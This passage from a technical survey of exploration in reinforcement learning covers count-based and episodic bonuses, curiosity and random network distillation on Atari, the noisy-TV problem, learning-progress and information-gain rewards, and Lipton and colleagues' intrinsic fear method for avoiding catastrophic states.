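| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 |
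| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 |

The bonuses made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge and little or none on the other six games. Private Eye scores swing widely during training, so the gap there is less meaningful than it looks. The list of hard games was made when learners were weaker. The random explorer had failed at Freeway in Lipton and colleagues' experiments, but Rainbow mastered the game with every method.

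The bonuses helped on a few of the 60 games and hurt by about as much on others. Pseudo-counts raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 but lowered it on Space Invaders from 4,172 to 2,229. The only method that improved on epsilon-greedy across the suite used no bonus and instead added learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights.

Researchers usually tune the weight β on Montezuma's Revenge, which might cause too much exploration in other games. Taïga and colleagues therefore tuned it again on five other games, but the bonuses still gave little benefit outside a few games. To test whether the bonuses needed more training, they also extended it to a billion frames. On the hard games, most scores levelled off or fell. Only random network distillation gained from the extra training on Montezuma's Revenge.

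They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. It replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare success without repeating it. This would explain why bonuses had looked better on older agents. A bonus still seems useful when random actions almost never reach a reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. In easier games, it can draw the agent away from points it already knows how to score.

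### Counts that restart with each episode

Counting visits over the whole of training has another drawback. Suppose an agent has walked 10,000 times down a corridor that leads to unexplored rooms. With β = 1, each further visit to the corridor gives a bonus of 0.01, so the agent has little reason to go back if it has not yet learned how good the rooms are. A within-episode count restarts from zero in every episode. The first visit to a state then gives a bonus of 1, the second 0.71 and the third 0.58, so the agent has a reason to keep moving and not retrace its steps.

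The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune with first separating novelty within an episode from novelty over the whole of training. Later agents replaced visit counts with a memory of the current episode, and gave a higher bonus to states unlike anything in it. The agent in *Never Give Up* (2020) uses both kinds of novelty. It compares each new state with its nearest neighbours in the episode's memory, then multiplies the result by a measure of novelty over all of training. The result of the comparison changes with every step, while the measure over training fades slowly over many episodes.

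*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) found that whether a lifetime count or a within-episode count works better depends on how similar the episodes are. If every episode takes place in a new maze, a lifetime count has the same problem as raw counts on Atari images, because every state is new. A within-episode count still discourages the agent from going in circles. If the maze stays the same, the lifetime count is more useful because it shows which areas the agent has rarely visited. The study also found that combining the two counts was more robust than using either alone, and its combined version set a new record on 16 dungeon-exploration tasks.

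### Bonuses that vanish once the dynamics are known

A purely within-episode bonus never runs out, so it can keep distorting the agent's choices after there is nothing left to learn. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bonus based on information gain, the amount by which a new observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. They proved that this bonus tends to zero if the agent's data eventually suffice to determine the dynamics. The values the agent learns then converge to those of the original task. In their experiments, an agent that used such a bonus while planning with a learned model did substantially better than the alternatives on a range of tasks with sparse rewards.

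The lifetime count bonus also tends to zero, but the usual theory behind it treats each state as a separate cell that the agent must visit repeatedly. Caron and colleagues' proof covers continuous worlds, where what the agent learns in one place also applies nearby.

A bonus can also vanish too soon. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the information gain from one observation is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. Kolter and Ng's result implies that a bonus this small produces too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Experiments by Bellemare and colleagues on 60 Atari games were consistent with this. After 200 million frames, a bonus of 1/√N outperformed one closely related to information gain, and a bonus of 1/N did poorly. Caron and colleagues proved that their bonus ends, but this does not prove that the agent has explored enough by then.

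Recent theoretical work still uses count bonuses. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds on MBIE-EB for problems in which the agent cannot always observe its reward. The usual case for optimism is weaker in these problems, because a visit can correct the agent's estimate of the reward only if the agent observes the reward.

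## Bonuses for prediction error and new information

Pseudo-counts depend on a density model that can measure how similar images are, and such models are hard to run at scale. A second family of bonuses uses prediction error instead of counts. A neural network makes a prediction about each new experience, and the agent gets a larger bonus when the error is larger. This is Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme with bigger networks, and it still rewards the agent for observing random events, such as coin tosses, that the network can't learn to predict.

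### From prediction error to reward

The prediction usually comes from a forward model, a network that takes in the current state and the agent's action and predicts what the agent will observe next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, turn its error into a reward in four steps:

1. The agent observes x, takes action a and then observes the result, x′.
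2. An embedding network φ converts x′ into a shorter list of numbers, the features φ(x′).
3. The forward model f predicts those features from x and a alone.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the two as its reward:

intrinsic reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

If the model predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and the actual features are (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The model then trains on this transition, so the reward for repeating it tends to fall. The squared distance is used in place of surprisal, −log p(φ(x′) | x, a), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. The two are equivalent, up to constants, if the model's predictions are bell curves of a fixed width.

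### Which features to predict

Burda and colleagues had the forward model predict 512 features rather than the screen itself, because even a reduced Atari screen of 84 by 84 has 7,056 pixels, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error. They wanted the features to be compact, keep the important information, and stay stable during training. Stability matters because the reward changes when the features do, and a changing reward is harder to learn from.

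None of the options they tried clearly has all three properties. Raw pixels keep all the information in the image and are stable, but they aren't compact. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, gives compact features, but these shift as it trains and may still contain noise. Random features come from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values, so they are stable but may lose important information.

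Inverse-dynamics features come from an embedding network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. Training doesn't push the network to encode anything that doesn't help with this prediction. In a driving game, the features would include the position of the agent's car but could leave out clouds drifting across the sky. Unpredictable clouds would then add nothing to the forward model's error, so the agent would earn no bonus for watching them.

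The filter also removes things that matter. Aubret and colleagues point out that the features can miss anything the agent controls only in the long run, such as an effect that appears several steps after the action. The filter also doesn't remove randomness that the agent's own actions trigger, because those effects help to identify the action.

### Playing 54 environments without a score

Burda and colleagues then tested how well agents perform with this reward alone. Their 54 environments comprised 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a walking robot, a juggling task, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no extrinsic reward and no signal that an episode had ended. That signal can reveal much of the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, death matters to the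 agent only because it returns the agent to the familiar start of the game.

The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents. In the study's main text, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix, which describes most of the training period, gives 71% and 67%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55% of the games. Prediction from raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

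In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a by-product of its curiosity. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent found 11 levels and secret rooms, and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator broke down. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

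These results reflect the design of video games as much as the effects of curiosity. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that players who seek out new things make progress. Factories and roads aren't designed that way, and the study doesn't show that curiosity would lead to useful behaviour there.

Inverse-dynamics features did have an advantage on unfamiliar levels. After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of feature learned the second level faster than agents starting from scratch. On the third level, where the colour scheme changes from day to night, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training.

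Curiosity also helped on tasks with rare rewards. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end, an agent trained only on the extrinsic reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. On five Atari games with sparse rewards, adding the bonus raised the average score in four, though mostly by a small amount, and each average came from only three runs.

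### Random network distillation

The features in a forward-model bonus can be random because they only need to give the model something to predict. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, drops the prediction of the future as well. It uses two networks that both look at the observation the agent has just reached:

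- **The target network** has random weights that never change, and turns the observation into a list of numbers.
- **The predictor network** trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers.

The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs. The predictor's output closely matches the other only for observations like those it has trained on, so the error works as a measure of novelty even though the outputs themselves have no meaning.

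"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested this with images of handwritten digits. It trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new images of it. The experiment also showed that ordinary training didn't produce a predictor that copied the target on every input, which would have eliminated the bonus even in places the agent had never visited.

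The method takes little compute, since the bonus for a batch of observations needs only one pass through a network. It needs careful scaling because the target network can't adapt to its inputs. RND therefore standardises each pixel, limits the result to between −5 and 5, and divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

### Two value estimates for two kinds of reward

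Adding the bonus to the extrinsic reward forces both to share a discount factor and to stop counting at the same moment. In RND, the agent's network has two value outputs instead, one trained on extrinsic returns and one on intrinsic returns. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the total value is just

V = V_E + V_I.

This lets the extrinsic return stop at the end of the game while the intrinsic return continues into the next one. A novel room is still worth finding even if the agent has to start a new game to reach it. If the extrinsic return also continued, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat this forever.

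The two returns can also use different discount factors. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value with a discount factor of 0.999, but less than 1% with 0.99. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising the intrinsic one as well made them worse.

When both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single value estimate did slightly better than two separate ones. Letting the intrinsic return continue past that point led agents to explore more rooms, though their average scores stayed about the same.

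### Scores in 2018, and the games since

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for forward-model error that used the same random features and the same two value outputs. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. These were the average scores in 2018, after about two billion frames:

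| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Scores varied widely between runs, partly because a single choice, such as which way to leave the first room, could determine the rest of the run.

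The agent rarely finished that level because of a key puzzle. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the player has to collect at least three keys and save two for the end. Saving a key means giving up the immediate reward for opening a nearer door, and the RND bonus was too small to make up for that. RND's inventors concluded that it can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

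Later agents have far surpassed RND's score on Montezuma's Revenge, but researchers still use the game to compare exploration methods, with RND as one of the baselines. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tree search guided by uncertainty to explore Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture, which it counts among the most challenging exploration benchmarks on Atari. *TopoExplore* (2026) builds on Go-Explore, an earlier method that keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. For Montezuma's Revenge, TopoExplore reads the room, the keys and the player's position from the game's memory, whereas RND uses only the screen image.

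### The noisy-TV problem

The score of 400 for forward-model error in Montezuma's Revenge is far below the score with no bonus. The researchers saw this agent going back and forth between two rooms. Because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, an agent near the boundary couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, which looked completely different. The forward model's error, and therefore the bonus, stayed high however often the agent crossed.

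This is an example of the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never stops watching. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

1. The network has seen too few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The network lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. Training has failed to find the best answer the network could give.

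Uncertainty is a reason to explore only if more experience can reduce it. Researchers call this reducible uncertainty epistemic, and the irreducible uncertainty of random outcomes aleatoric. A forward model's prediction error includes both. Random network distillation (RND) avoids error from random outcomes because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids error from an inadequate model because its predictor can represent the target.

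The large-scale study added a noisy TV to the maze with nine rooms, along with an action that changed the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently given enough time.

RND can have this problem too. Its target is predictable for any given picture, but static produces a different picture at every step, so the predictor's error may stay high. For this reason, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests two versions of RND in a world where half the places display noise. One version receives the agent's position and the other receives the noisy picture.

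### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy of 1991 was to reward improvement in the predictions. Robotics researchers independently arrived at a similar idea, the learning-progress hypothesis, while modelling human curiosity. Oudeyer (2018) reviews their work in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The reward is proportional to the recent fall in prediction error:

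intrinsic reward ∝ earlier error − present error

The world in *Curiosity-Critic* shows how rewarding prediction error differs from rewarding progress. Each place displays 200 pixels that are either on or off. In the noisy half, each pixel changes at random, so the best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel. With that prediction, the distance between prediction and picture is always √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for error receives this amount on every visit, while one rewarded for progress receives nothing once the model has learned to predict 0.5.

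In the Playground Experiment of the mid-2000s, a four-legged robot lay on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The learning robot divided its actions and situations into groups and tracked how fast its predictions improved in each. It usually chose the group where they were improving fastest. In every run it moved from simpler activities to more complex ones in recognisable stages, although no one had programmed the order.

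Progress is harder to measure than error because it requires comparing two versions of the model. Measured progress also depends on how efficiently the model learns from a small batch of data. An activity that is still too difficult yields no progress, just like one that is purely random. Oudeyer's robots chose their activities partly at random, so they would eventually retry an activity that had been too difficult.

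Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, adapt the idea to large neural networks with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. A forward model trains at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the errors of the forward model's previous version were in each situation. The reward is

intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the present version.

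If the mean squared error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it stays at 0.25, as with random pixels, the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues train an error model instead of keeping a copy of the old forward model because they prove that comparing with a single old model can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero exactly when the agent learns nothing and is otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. Because this is only a lower bound, a larger reward does not necessarily mean that the agent has learned more.

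### Information gain

A bonus for information gain measures learning directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible parameters θ of its forward model and updates it after each observation. The reward is

information gain = KL( p(θ | old data and new observation) ‖ p(θ | old data) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. It is zero if the observation changed nothing.

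An agent that plans ahead needs an estimate before it acts. It can average over the next states it thinks possible, which gives

expected information gain = H[p(s′ | s, a)] − average over θ of H[p(s′ | s, a, θ)].

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution, here in bits. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true parameters.

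If the agent knows that a coin is fair, the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the parameters wouldn't reduce it, so the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the entropy is again 1 bit, but it would drop to zero if the agent knew which coin it had. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and after one toss the agent has nothing left to learn. A surprise bonus would be the same for the first toss of either coin.

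Caron and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version, they made the car's movements noisier at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As a forward model learned from random driving, expected information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and total entropy levelled off well above zero. They then gave a planning agent 1,000 steps to get out of the valley. It succeeded in 18 of 20 runs with information gain as its bonus, but in only 8 with total entropy.

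Planning was essential to that result. When the noise was the same everywhere, an agent without planning never got out within 1,000 steps, whichever bonus it received. The planning agent used its model to simulate routes of up to 100 steps, so it could head for places where it expected to learn something.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires the agent to update its beliefs about every parameter after every step, which is impractical for a large network. The computing time for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that handles uncertainty well, grows with the cube of the number of observations. VIME, an algorithm from 2016, approximates the beliefs with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Aubret and colleagues note that VIME's inventors showed its benefits only in simple environments.

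### Disagreement among several models

A method that takes less computation trains several forward models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. The models disagree where they have little data. With enough data on a fair coin, they all predict heads with a probability of one half, so they no longer disagree, even though the coin is still random.

This approximates the expected information gain. If each model in the ensemble represents one plausible value of θ, the formula becomes the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For example, if half the models are sure of heads and half are sure of tails, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the bonus is 1 bit. Some versions use the variance of the predicted next states instead.

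An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much training as one. A source of noise can still attract the agent until the models' predictions about it converge, which takes time. Models that learn from the same data could also converge on a wrong prediction, which would end the bonus too soon.

### How the remedies cope with noise

Hou and colleagues compared these bonuses in their own version of Mountain Car. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could trigger an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent attracted to noise therefore stopped exploring altogether. These are the averages over five runs:

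| Bonus | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward-model error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Inverse-dynamics features failed almost completely, as one would expect when the agent's own actions cause the noise. Learning progress held up best, but its lead over the ensemble was smaller than the variation between its runs. Without noise, learning progress explored less than the ensemble did.

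Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, from 2022, uses its forward model to predict how variable each outcome will be, then subtracts this from the prediction error. Hou and colleagues tested it on a sequence of digit images in which a zero always led to the same zero, while a one led to a random other digit. Its rewards for both transitions took about 400 steps to fall to zero, compared with about 150 for learning progress. Until then the two rewards differed, which would have drawn an agent towards the random transition for a while.

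In 2022, Aubret and colleagues wrote that researchers usually tested learning progress and information gain in environments much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge. Hou and colleagues have since tested their method on that game, where it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million in the same tests.

Like noise, rescaling novelty within each batch of episodes can make a bonus fail, according to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda. If the agent's episodes grow more alike, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the agent keeps receiving high rewards for novelty while exploring less and less.

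### When the best policy for the bonus explores badly

Experiments like these can't easily distinguish a bad bonus from an agent that has learned badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, avoid this problem by calculating which policies earn the most from each bonus. They count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if the first policy's records would, given enough time, let someone simulate whatever the second would have observed.

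Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes, inspection and play. If it chooses inspection, it finds out whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but the display stays blank afterwards. If it chooses play, it sees digits and colours that change at random according to rules it already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

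Inspection is the better choice by their standard, because an agent that has inspected knows the rules and can simulate the display, while one that has played can't work out the answer it missed by not inspecting. An alarm that has been silent so far could still ring later. Yet every policy that maximises a standard surprise bonus chooses to play, as does every policy that maximises a certain pseudo-count bonus over 64 steps or more. Maximising information gain leads to inspection, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

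Even a reward for changes in belief can favor a less informative action if it measures the change in the wrong way. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts at once. Another reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first action earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Each step of the second rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, for a total of 3. A reward based on information gain would favor the first action, which provides 4 bits, over the second, which provides 3.

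Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always ranks better exploration higher when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. This can fail with infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, where inspection and play both yield 2 bits in the long run without discounting. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy.

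## Intrinsic fear: a learned penalty for states close to catastrophe

Curiosity bonuses encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar states, but they do not keep it away from states it has already learned are disastrous. An agent built on a deep Q-network (DQN) can even forget that those states are disastrous after avoiding them for a while. Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear to address this problem. Their method stores the knowledge in a second network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within the next few steps. The agent receives a penalty proportional to that estimate.

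The method developed over several versions of one paper. The first, a conference submission from November 2016, included tests on only two small problems. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the papers at a workshop on reliable machine learning that year. A later version added tests on the Atari game Seaquest, and the March 2018 version has two theorems and tests on two more Atari games.

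### How a safe agent becomes unsafe again

Lipton and colleagues call the cycle of learning to avoid an accident, forgetting it and repeating it a Sisyphean curse, after the Greek mythical figure who had to push a boulder up a hill forever. They built a simple game called Adventure Seeker to show the cycle. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, on a hill that rises to the right. Each episode starts between 0.25 and 0.75. At every step the player moves 0.01 up or down, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and earns a reward equal to its position. The episode ends if the player goes past either end of the hill. A good policy needs only one threshold, moving the player up when it is below the threshold and down when it is above.

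A DQN quickly finds a nearly optimal threshold policy, but then alternates between it and a policy that always climbs. The player soon falls at a constant rate, which further training does not reduce. The reward encourages this mistake because each step towards the edge gives a little more reward than the last, until the player falls. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave, and so learns to press the blade harder and at a steeper angle.

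Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. The agent can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either edge. A plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times during training and, as on the hill, settled into a constant rate of failure.

The maximum in the Q-learning target could also cause the relapses, so Lipton and colleagues tried expected SARSA, a variant that replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the agent would actually take. It did not eliminate the relapses in either game. This is only weak evidence against the maximum as a cause, because the average and the maximum are nearly the same if the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time.

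Better evidence comes from Pong. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A human overseer blocked every such move at the start of training. The researchers then removed the block and relied on a penalty 46 points larger than their agents' best score, so that no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the area near the bottom most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

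To find the cause, they took an agent that still had the block in place and counted how often it tried to enter the zone. They varied two things: whether the agent picked its actions at random according to its policy or always took the most probable one, and whether it went on learning. These are the attempts per episode:

| How the agent picks actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
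|---|---:|---:|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. The rate of 0.079 amounts to one attempt in about 13 episodes. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter in one case and to zero in the other. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues took this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. The test shows that continued learning causes the relapses, but it can't distinguish a network that lacks recent examples of the catastrophe from one whose updates are unstable for some other reason.

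### Catastrophe states and danger states

The algorithm only has to detect a catastrophe state once the agent has entered it. Catastrophes are failures that end the episode in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, and lost lives in the Atari games.

A danger state is one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe state within a few steps. The designer chooses this number of steps, called the fear radius, based on roughly how much warning the agent needs. The designer doesn't have to describe what danger looks like, which would be far harder on a screen with thousands of pixels.

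Taken literally, the definition counts too many states as dangerous. The noise in Adventure Seeker has no upper limit, so the player could fall from anywhere on the hill in a single step, though the chance is negligible over most of it. In practice, the fear model learns only from what happened. If a skilled driver passes close to a cliff a thousand times without going over, the road beside the cliff will hardly appear among the model's examples of danger. What the model learns therefore depends on the policy the agent followed while gathering the data.

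### How the algorithm works

The agent trains two networks side by side. One is an ordinary DQN, and the other is the fear model F, which has the same design except that it outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition in the usual replay buffer.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm looks back over the episode. It puts the last few states, as many as the fear radius specifies, into a danger buffer and all the earlier ones into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, every state goes into the danger buffer.
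3. After each step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
4. The DQN trains on a batch from the replay buffer, with a target that includes the penalty.

For a transition to state s′ that is not a catastrophe, the target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′),

where λ is the fear factor. If s′ is a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is r − λ.

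The danger buffer solves the problem of rare examples by supplying 16 of the 32 states in every batch used to train the fear model, however long ago the last catastrophe was. Both buffers grow only when a catastrophe happens, so once the agent stops failing, the fear model keeps training on examples from the same past catastrophes.

The penalty also works despite the maximum in the Q-learning target, because it applies to the approach itself and does not have to spread backwards from the accident. In Murphy's column of three cells, a cost of 1 at the top exit left the value of moving up from the middle cell at about 0.73. If the fear model rates the top cell at 0.5 and the fear factor is 1, the penalty reduces that value by 0.5, to about 0.23.

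Because training is balanced, the fear model's output is not a true probability. Suppose episodes last 200 steps and the fear radius is 20, so danger states make up 10% of the total. If a state makes up the same share of both buffers, its real chance of coming within 20 steps of a catastrophe is 10%, but the fear model learns to output 0.5. With episodes of 2,000 steps, the real chance would be 1% and the output would still be 0.5. The model therefore exaggerates the danger of ambiguous states, and the exaggeration grows as the agent learns to survive longer.

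The algorithm phases in the penalty gradually. At step t the fear factor is

λₜ = min(λ, λ t / k),

where k is the step at which it reaches full strength. Early in training, Cart-Pole episodes last fewer than 20 steps. With a fear radius of 20, every state then counts as dangerous, and Lipton and colleagues found that the fear model could not learn properly. They raised the fear factor over the first million steps in that game. In Adventure Seeker, 1,000 steps were enough.

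### What fear can cost: Theorem 1

Because fear changes the reward, the agent may learn a policy that is worse at the original task. Theorem 1 limits that loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most ε, the best policy under fear loses at most λε in average reward.

The proof is short. Let η(π) be the average reward of a policy π on the original task, and η_F(π) its average reward after subtracting the fear penalties. Let π\* be the best policy for the original task and π′ the best policy with the penalties included.

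- The policy π\* pays a penalty of at most λ, and pays it at most a fraction ε of the time, so η_F(π\*) ≥ η(π\*) − λε.
- The policy π′ does at least as well under fear as any other, so η_F(π′) ≥ η_F(π\*).
- Penalties can only lower an average, so η(π′) ≥ η_F(π′).

Together these give η(π′) ≥ η(π\*) − λε. If the best policy never enters a danger state, ε is zero and adding fear does not reduce the return, whatever the fear factor.

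The guarantee is weaker when the best policy enters danger states. Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 40 in Adventure Seeker. If the best policy spends 5% of its time in danger states, the bound on the loss in average reward is 40 × 0.05 = 2. Average reward can't fall by more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this bound is uninformative. A loss of no more than 0.1 is guaranteed only if the best policy spends at most one step in 400 in danger states. The best policy is most likely to exceed that limit in tasks like Adventure Seeker, where reward rises all the way to the edge.

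The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. An agent that hovers around 0.85 on the hill would have to rise by 0.15 to fall off the top, but five consecutive upward steps raise it by only 0.05 on average. It would almost never come within five steps of a fall, and it would still earn about 0.85 per step. That is at most 0.15 short of a perfect score, compared with a bound of 2.

In other tasks, a large fear factor changes which policy is best. Suppose one policy spends 5% of its time in danger and earns an average reward of 0.6, while the best policy that avoids danger altogether earns 0.5. With a fear factor of 1, the first policy is worth 0.55 after penalties and is still better. With a fear factor of 40, it is worth −1.4, so the agent switches to the safe policy and gives up 0.1 of the original reward. The two policies are worth the same at a fear factor of 2. Whether the switch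 is desirable depends on how bad a catastrophe is, which the original reward may not reflect.

The theorem covers only how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear penalty. It compares optimal policies, not those a DQN learns, and it does not guarantee fewer catastrophes.

### An imperfect fear model: Theorem 2

Theorem 1 treats the fear model as correct, whereas a real one makes mistakes. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that plans with an imperfect fear model, and bounds how much worse it does than an agent with a perfect one. It also lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor, γ_plan, than the true one. Leaving out constants, the average loss is with high probability at most

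λ × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_plan) × (C + log(1/δ)) / N + (γ − γ_plan) / (1 − γ_plan).

N is the number of examples the fear model was trained on, and C is the model's VC dimension, which measures how complicated a boundary it can learn between dangerous and safe states. The bound fails with probability at most δ.

If the agent plans with the true discount factor, the second term disappears and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The fear factor multiplies the error, so a strong penalty needs an accurate fear model. With a fear factor of 40, an average error of 1% can produce a loss of about 0.4, ignoring constants.

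A shorter planning horizon makes the agent less sensitive to the fear model's errors, but it increases the second term, which no amount of training data reduces. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.98, the first term halves and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, which is half of the largest possible average reward.

Guarantees of this kind also depend on training examples that represent the states the agent will meet. Intrinsic fear may not meet this condition, because its examples come from episodes that ended in catastrophe, often under much older policies. An agent that has since learned to survive may reach states unlike any in either buffer. The theorem gives reason to expect that small errors do limited damage, but it doesn't guarantee what the fear model will output in unfamiliar states.

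### Results on the hill and with the pole

In the two small problems, Lipton and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 128 units and averaged the results over five runs. They set the fear radius in Adventure Seeker to 5 because the player needs only a few steps of warning to get away from the edge. All agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling for good within 14 attempts, while the plain DQN kept falling.

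Cart-Pole needed a larger fear radius. With a short one, some runs survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspected that these intermediate values helped the agent respond to a worsening situation while it could still recover. They raised the fear radius to 20 so that some states would appear in both buffers and receive intermediate scores. With that setting, the agents with intrinsic fear did far better than plain DQNs.

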